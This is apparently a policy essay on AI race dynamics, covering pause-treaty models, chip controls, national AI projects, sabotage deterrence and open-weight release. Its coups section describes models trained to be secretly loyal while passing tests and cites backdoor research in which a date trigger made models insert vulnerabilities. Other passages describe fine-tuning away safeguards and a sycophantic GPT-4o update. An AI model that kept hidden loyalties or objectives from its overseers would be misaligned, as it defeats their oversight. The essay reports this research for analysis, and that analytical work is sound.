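If both countries pause for 12 months and work on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent that the leader can achieve alone. An agreement is valuable because it can last longer. The leader can't pause alone for more than a year without being overtaken, whereas a joint pause of 24 months brings the risk down to 7 per cent and one of 36 months to 2.3 per cent, again if the first country to finish ends the danger. (If it doesn't, the 24-month pause leaves 79 per cent.)

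Each country must then be able to respond if the other secretly resumes development. During the pause the capability gap stays the same, but both countries' compute keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two years. By then the leader has lost about half its time to respond, even though a comparison of the two countries' models would show no change.

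To turn this into a date, Gan assigns a value to each outcome for each country. Honest cooperation is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, it ends up in the open race. Compared with cooperating, cheating gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

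Inspectors with 12 months to find a violation can reach 32 per cent with fairly light monitoring. As that time shrinks, they have to monitor more intensively, which costs both countries more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the two countries could still prevent cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

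Month 18.9 is therefore the last date on which these two imaginary countries could agree to continue, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. It moves a great deal when Gan changes the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
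| Inspectors also ensure that both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the length of the proposed pause sets the limit. By month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, a rival that starts cheating no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts. Matched safety research also helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which leaves less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspections.

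The example is less reassuring than it looks. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. Gan also assumes that governments put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent, half the figure his scenario implies. If they believed the full 80 per cent, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to race would not be credible for the first six months. Cooperation would be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development had only a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement would fail almost at once.

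Gan also makes the agreement look more fragile by counting the leader as having lost once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. But if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end, the leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. Cheating would therefore gain this follower little unless it could use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as disabling the leader's computers.

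### Can rivals hold back without a treaty?

If a country in Gan's game could advance without being caught, it would choose to, whatever the other country did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that the AI race fits this model. Two economic models from 2026 show how the game could be different.

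*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the stronger AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can occur, which would end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

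A company that races gets ahead of safety at a speed of 1 − *g*. When both race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. But a company whose rival races regardless gives up the larger amount (1 − *g*)*α* by holding back, since it suffers from the rival's progress anyway. If the hazard of racing, averaged over the race in a particular way, is below the smaller amount, the companies can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above the larger amount, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. If it is between the two, each company will do what it expects the other to do.

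One of their examples shows how much those expectations matter. The two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that keeps to a safe pace while its rival races, and starts racing again when the rival draws level, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. So it races, although slowing down would have reduced its earnings by only 1.5 per cent. If it expected the rival to slow down too after catching up, it would hold back and both would be better off. In this middle range, a government that keeps insisting the other side will never stop may help cause the race it fears.

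Secrecy makes this harder, as it does in Gan's model. A company that can hide its progress builds a lead before its rival reacts, and in part of the middle range a safe pace survives only if others find out quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who can see models before release. Between states, though, more openness may not always help. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that learning each other's capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, because rivals may discover that they are far apart or nearly level.

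Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the more each puts into speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good, since a disaster would hit them whether they took part or not. But the three also find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work.

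This contradicts the critics' assumption that the rival keeps going, but it depends on the company being convincing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies in that model make their choices once and can't revise them. Real companies can change their minds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, and a rival that expects this has less reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, companies can change speed at any time, so their result is a better guide to a voluntary pause. They also think it might apply to competition between the United States and China. But the two companies in their model share a single level of safety knowledge, so it can't show what happens when one is less careful.

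### What arms control suggests

Supporters of unilateral restraint often argue that a first move can invite a response, as it did at the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later doubted that Russia had finished its part.

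In August 1985, Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. But the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

The history of biological weapons is closest to what the critics fear, because a less careful rival carried on after the United States stopped. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned such weapons. It then secretly built a much larger programme, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Yet the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage over a country that still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so even this case doesn't show that stopping alone hands a rival the lead.

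Restraint seems to have spread most easily when the weapons were of little use to either side, as short-range nuclear weapons were by 1991. Frontier AI earns enormous sums and may be decisive in war, so a rival would give up far more by showing the same restraint. Agreements with inspections are better precedents, but they are rare. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model may also learn how the existing ones work. Gan's monitoring cost leaves out this risk, so his dates are probably too generous in that respect.

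His results still suggest how a leader could make the first move at little risk. A leader that stops early and uses the time for safety research gets nearly all the benefit of a joint pause in the first year, even if it stops alone. It can offer the rival an agreement during that year and restart if the offer fails. But it should make the offer well before the year ends, because once the follower has caught up, either side could take the lead immediately by secretly advancing. If being ahead is what matters, no amount of monitoring can deter that.

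## Does backing one leading project provoke rivals and concentrate power?

A country can stop first and restart in time only if it has a lead, so some people who worry about AI want to make that lead as long as possible. The United States, perhaps with other democracies, would keep advanced chips from its rivals, guard its models against theft, and possibly merge its leading companies into one national project. Once AI became dangerous, it would slow down and use the months it had gained for safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a commission that advises Congress, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. The commission, however, was more interested in winning than in slowing down afterwards.

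The strategy works as its supporters intend if the lead lasts, the leader slows down, and the people in charge can be trusted. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. American scientists began it because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, quit for reasons of conscience. Despite tight security, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949, ending the American lead after four years. Stolen AI model weights would be easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because they don't require plutonium.

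### Would a longer lead slow the race?

A country that is far ahead has less reason to hurry, so going faster now could let it go slower later. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging American AI companies, takes this argument seriously. A single project could pool the chips those companies now divide. But China might merge its own companies in response, and might do it faster. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the American project, or China could try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. If pooling chips added four months to a seven-month lead and China's response took away six, the project would have five months to spend on safety instead of seven.

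The size of that response depends on how hard China is already racing. If it is going as fast as it can, an American project can't provoke it into going faster. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this view, because it sets targets for how widely the economy uses AI. Chinese companies may still be racing even if their government is not, and they are only months behind. But if Rendall and his co-authors are right, an American crash programme is less urgent and more likely to provoke China into racing.

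The favoured scenario also requires the leader to be willing to use its lead for safety, which is the scenario's least plausible part. A government that justified a merger by the need to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. Nobody Zilan Qian spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests the same problem. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and someone who believes that has little reason to give up any of the lead.

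A single merged project would have fewer systems to secure against theft and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. China might take the merger as a sign that the United States expected AI to be decisive, and try harder to steal the model weights. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skills to overcome strong defences. The government could also protect several companies without merging them.

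### Sabotage as an answer to a lead

Rivals might attack a leading project instead of trying to overtake it, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that built superintelligence and controlled it could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly disrupting its training runs and, if that failed, by destroying its data centres. Since every state could expect this, none would dare to bid for dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They want governments to make it more stable by saying in advance what would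 provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore contains a backfire claim about national projects: the closer one comes to a decisive advantage, the more its rivals gain by attacking it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why deterrence would need a threat of sabotage at all. In a nuclear standoff, suppose that a first strike costs *I* to mount and succeeds with probability *π*. Success is worth *V*, and failure brings a disaster that costs *D*. A state that waits survives, so striking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than

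(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify the strike. If the disaster is ten times worse, that threshold rises to 1,002. So people are less tempted to start a nuclear war when it would be more terrible.

In an AI race, a state that waits gets no such safety, because its rival may build the dangerous system instead. If the rival is equally likely to cause a disaster, the expected loss (1 − *π*)*D* is the same whether the state goes ahead or waits, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves only *I*/*π*. In the example, going ahead is worthwhile for any prize worth more than 2, however bad the disaster. A credible threat of sabotage would raise this threshold by making success less likely, but even if rivals could stop nine attempts out of ten, it would rise only to 20, still far below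 the 102 of the nuclear case.

Rivals can stop an attempt only if they notice it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that noticing is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see a better algorithm running on the same computers, which can greatly advance a project. A state that isn't sure what its rival is doing may attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that mutual sabotage never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which no state could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

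If a national project guarded its models well, an attack on it could be more destructive, because rivals would lose the milder ways of attacking. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see promise in deterrence, because each country would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up. But they expect it to delay AI rather than stop it permanently, and they warn that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

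There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would fire those missiles. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and his colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that seems as harmless as a computer program. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take similar risks if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

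Critics also dispute whether threatening sabotage is legitimate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. It grants that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expects attitudes to change. Until they do, a government that bombed a data centre would struggle to persuade anyone that it was defending itself. The danger of an attack is therefore probably small while the American lead is only months and nobody can show that it would be decisive, but it would grow if the strategy of backing one project succeeded.

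Some proposals try to keep the lead but make it less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to trample them. They would need to trust it only enough to prefer waiting to war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that both sides show restraint and make themselves harder to overwhelm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and drop the aim of winning. They want the United States to be able to withstand whatever its adversaries do with AI, which would frighten others less than a bid for dominance. Promises of restraint offer weaker protection because the next president could break them.

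### What chip controls have achieved

Chip export controls are the part of the strategy that the United States has tried. In October 2022 it banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, equivalent to more than half a million chips at roughly $12,000 each.

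Smugglers have made up for some of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely around 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban.

China's own factories have made up for some of it too. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its output for 2025. But Nvidia is growing as well, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's AI chips would have about 5 per cent of the total computing power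 of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. These chips differ greatly in power, so adding up their numbers would mean little. Even so, smuggling and domestic production have clearly not replaced what China could otherwise have bought. In Gan's model of two countries, the leader can pause for a year because the follower is short of compute.

It is harder to judge whether the controls also provoked China, because China wanted its own chip industry long before they were imposed. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" programme, launched the following year, aimed for China to make 70 per cent of the chips it used by 2025. Helen Toner is interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose research helped to shape the controls. She told 80,000 Hours that by 2015 at the latest China was assuming the United States would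 cut off its chip supply. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, before the AI chip controls, seemed to confirm this.

Toner thinks the controls on chipmaking equipment added little to China's hostility, while the effect of the chip controls is more debatable. She also considers the equipment controls the better policy, because only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so China can't buy them elsewhere. Without those machines, China would remain dependent on American chips. Toner complains that the government has enforced the equipment controls poorly while debate focused on chips.

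China has increased its efforts since 2022. Its national fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, more than in either earlier round. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the Dutch machine. According to the report, the government hoped it would produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The controls probably made China spend more on a plan it already had.

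China has also refused chips it could have bought. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, but in August 2026 Nvidia was still assuming no data-centre sales to China in its forecast, according to HotHardware. Rob Wiblin asked Toner in an interview how it could be smart for one country to withhold the chips and for the other to refuse them. Toner suspected that China might be bargaining. But both countries could be right if the United States cares more about its advantage now and China cares more about helping its own chipmakers grow. The controls are therefore most useful if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. If it takes fifteen years, they may have helped to create a rival chip industry that the United States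 can no longer restrict.

American officials have not agreed on what the chip export controls are for. At first they talked about China's army and human rights abuses, then about stopping China from building very advanced AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning the AI race meant a larger share of the chip market. A government with that goal would sell China the chips that America's lead depends on.

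The controls have not prevented the two countries from cooperating. In November 2024, two years after the first ban, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, the Express Tribune reported. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may build AI, so they are weak evidence that the two countries could agree on a slowdown. But they are evidence against the claim that competing for a lead rules out cooperation.

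### How a few people could take power

The people who control the leading project might also use it against their own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many others to go along. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. A president or general could avoid such refusals by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally.

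A coup could also begin inside an AI company. An executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to be secretly loyal to them but behave normally in every test. The army and the government might then adopt the model, and if it helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Alternatively, a small group might keep the strongest model for itself and use vast numbers of copies to plan, hack computers and design weapons, while everyone else had only weaker systems.

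Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, but researchers have tested one part of it, which is whether a model can keep a hidden behaviour through safety training. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, although responding to a date is much simpler than staying loyal to one person. In a later experiment at Anthropic, four teams looked for a secret objective in a model, and only the three with access to its weights and training data found it.

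A single project would make both secret loyalty and private access more likely. A monopoly could keep its best model private, while competing companies sell theirs because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. Fewer experts outside the project would be able to find a secret loyalty. The project would also probably work more closely with the government, since the president's attention would no longer be divided among several companies.

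The risk that one leading project concentrates power depends partly on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a very fast, concentrated advance, the first project to build artificial general intelligence could eventually determine what happened next for the whole world. Others would regain power only if the project chose to give it back. In a slower advance, rivals would have time to catch up and governments would have time to respond.

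### Are a few developers easier to oversee?

Toner is wary of any plan that relies on a very small number of developers. Even if such a plan avoids disaster, it would leave a few people in control of an extremely powerful technology, and small groups with that much power have usually treated everyone else badly. She thinks people who consider concentration necessary should be alarmed by it and plan how to undo it, but they often treat it as a solution. She doesn't conclude that everyone should build whatever they like.

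The reply is that two companies can reach an agreement more easily than ten, and a regulator can watch two more closely. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that dispersed development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. The race models support this reply up to a point. In Gan's model, two racing companies pose less risk than three, but a common rule lowers the risk much further. Most of the benefit therefore comes from stopping the race, which doesn't require merging companies.

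Having only one project to monitor helps little if its overseers can't enforce their decisions. Toner saw this at OpenAI, where she was one of four board members who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to do so, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked only because another company would hire them. Employees of a national monopoly would not have that option, so they could not use the threat either to protect a leader or to resist one.

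Governments could design a single project with safeguards, such as forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. One stricter design would give the project the sole right to pretrain larger models and ban it from all other business. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to offer good products to survive, but a monopoly would have to do so only if a policy required it, and policies are easier to reverse than competition. Holden Karnofsky, in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, raises a related worry that if governments are given more options, nobody knows who will be in office when those options are used.

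Chip controls concentrate power too. Wiblin pointed out that if nearly all compute were in the United States, even friendly countries could be at its mercy, and Toner thought that was probably right. Yet exporting the chips can be worse. American companies have justified supplying hundreds of thousands of chips to the United Arab Emirates by saying that China would otherwise do so, though China can't make enough for itself. Toner notes that the Emirates is an autocracy that bans political parties, so sending chips there would not put them under more democratic control.

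### When the risk of losing control decides the matter

According to Wiblin, equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Someone near 1 in 1,000 would think a single project creates much more risk than it removes, while someone near 1 in 2 might accept it as the lesser evil.

Suppose that with several developers and no common rules, a small group has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power if people keep control of AI. A single project would double that chance to 10 per cent but cut the risk of losing control by 30 per cent. Keeping several developers under common safety rules would cut the risk of losing control by 15 per cent and leave the chance of a seizure at 5 per cent. The table gives the chance of either disaster under each option.

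| Chance of losing control without common rules | Several developers, no common rules | One project | Several developers, common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 16.3% | 13.1% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 41.5% | 45.4% |

A single project is better than unregulated competition when the chance of losing control is above about 16 per cent, but it is better than several developers under common rules only when that chance is above 28 per cent. Comparing a national project with unregulated competition therefore makes it look better than it is.

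These inputs are invented, and the table treats the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who considers a dictatorship half as bad as losing control would prefer one project to unregulated competition if they put the risk of losing control at about 8 per cent or more. But a high risk is not enough to justify centralising AI, because the result also depends on how much a single project would help. If China raced harder in response, so that the project cut the risk of losing control by less than about 6 per cent of its original value, even someone who put that risk at 1 in 2 should prefer several developers. And if common rules made AI as safe as a merger would, one project would never be the better choice.

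Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AI development would probably do net harm, mainly by concentrating power, but it stresses its uncertainty. That judgment seems reasonable for merging projects, but it is too harsh for controls on chipmaking equipment, which lengthen the lead without putting the whole industry under one management.

Some measures reduce both dangers. Wiblin thinks techniques for finding goals that a model acquired by accident might also work for finding a loyalty that somebody put there on purpose. Governments could require inspections for both now, before deciding how many projects there should be. They could still merge the companies later if the risk of losing control turned out to be high, but they might never be able to break up a project whose leaders already controlled the strongest AI in the world.

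## Does releasing model weights openly enable serious misuse?

Some people who fear that one company or government will control the strongest AI want developers to publish their models' weights. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. They are not quite the same as open-source software, because most developers keep the training data and much of the code private.

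Supporters also think open release can make AI safer. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and some alignment research requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies with closed models rarely give. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Open models also give users more control. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Defenders benefit too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight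 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

In the favoured scenario, defenders gain at least as much from open models as attackers do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The balance probably depends on the kind of attack. When an open model finds a flaw in a program, its maker can fix it for every user, but nobody can fix the human body that way, and a new vaccine takes months at best. The favoured scenario is therefore more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons.

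### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the open model it released that August, because it has no way to delete the copies people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

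Developers can also monitor a closed model for misuse and ban the people responsible, but they can't see how an open model is used on someone else's computer. A licence may forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Anyone who runs a model can switch off the separate filters that screen questions and answers, and further training can undo the model's own tendency to refuse. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to have no safeguards. Users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to harmless work. If the developer later fixes a flaw, it can't make users adopt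 the new version.

Cost is a partial barrier to misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), joint guidance from Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that the largest open models need expensive computers and skilled staff, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for everybody else. The cost also falls quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

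### Compared with what?

None of this shows that a particular release does harm. Criminals could already write convincing fraudulent emails before language models existed, so an open model that writes them adds only whatever it makes cheaper or better. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the steps:

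1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
2. Work out how large that risk is without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier research on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. This lack of evidence doesn't show that open models are either safe or dangerous, though people sometimes cite the framework as proof that they are safe.

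### OpenAI's test of its own model

OpenAI tried to supply some of that evidence before it released gpt-oss. Most developers test whether the model they are about to publish refuses dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could make of it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model as an attacker might, first to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

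They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk, the level at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On a new set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, even the unaltered gpt-oss beat its open rivals by more than chance would explain. In hacking, the altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues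 concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier.

The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training. They also used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might achieve by getting round its safeguards. If those safeguards stop many attackers, the comparison understates the risk of releasing an open model that matches o3. OpenAI was also judging its own product, but its method was much stricter than testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, and other developers could use it.

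The conclusion applies only to a model from August 2025. Open models have improved a great deal since then, especially at hacking.

### What AI help was worth in a laboratory

Written tests may also be a poor guide to what a person could do with a model's advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

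The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain that gap too (*P* = 0.059). When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

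So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. People with AI also got further through the procedures, which might matter to someone with more time than the trial's eight weeks. But experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, against 12 per cent of the others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model's high scores on biology questions evidently don't translate directly into practical skill for its users, and the case against gpt-oss would have rested on such scores.

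The trial used only closed models, so it did not test open release. But the companies' safety filters were switched off, which gave participants roughly the freedom of an open model. By April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability than o3 and GPT-5, two of the models in the trial. If general capability is a fair guide to ability in biology, anyone can now download a model about as helpful as those the participants used. The models in the trial seem to have helped complete novices only modestly. The trial can't show how much they would help a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting their mistakes.

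### How long open models take to catch up

The gap between open and closed models determines how long defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. A long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Anthropic model.

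The gap had narrowed since 2025, but it may widen again. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest advances ever in hacking, made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that open models might not match them on the same schedule. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In October Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking.

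A six-month lag is less reassuring when the frontier moves so fast. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network it attempted without hints, although those networks were different.

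Epoch AI has also shown how attackers could exploit a flaw after it is fixed but before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So even when defenders find and fix a flaw first, users can still be attacked if the update arrives late. Software companies can partly solve this problem by preparing to deliver updates faster.

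### Misuse so far

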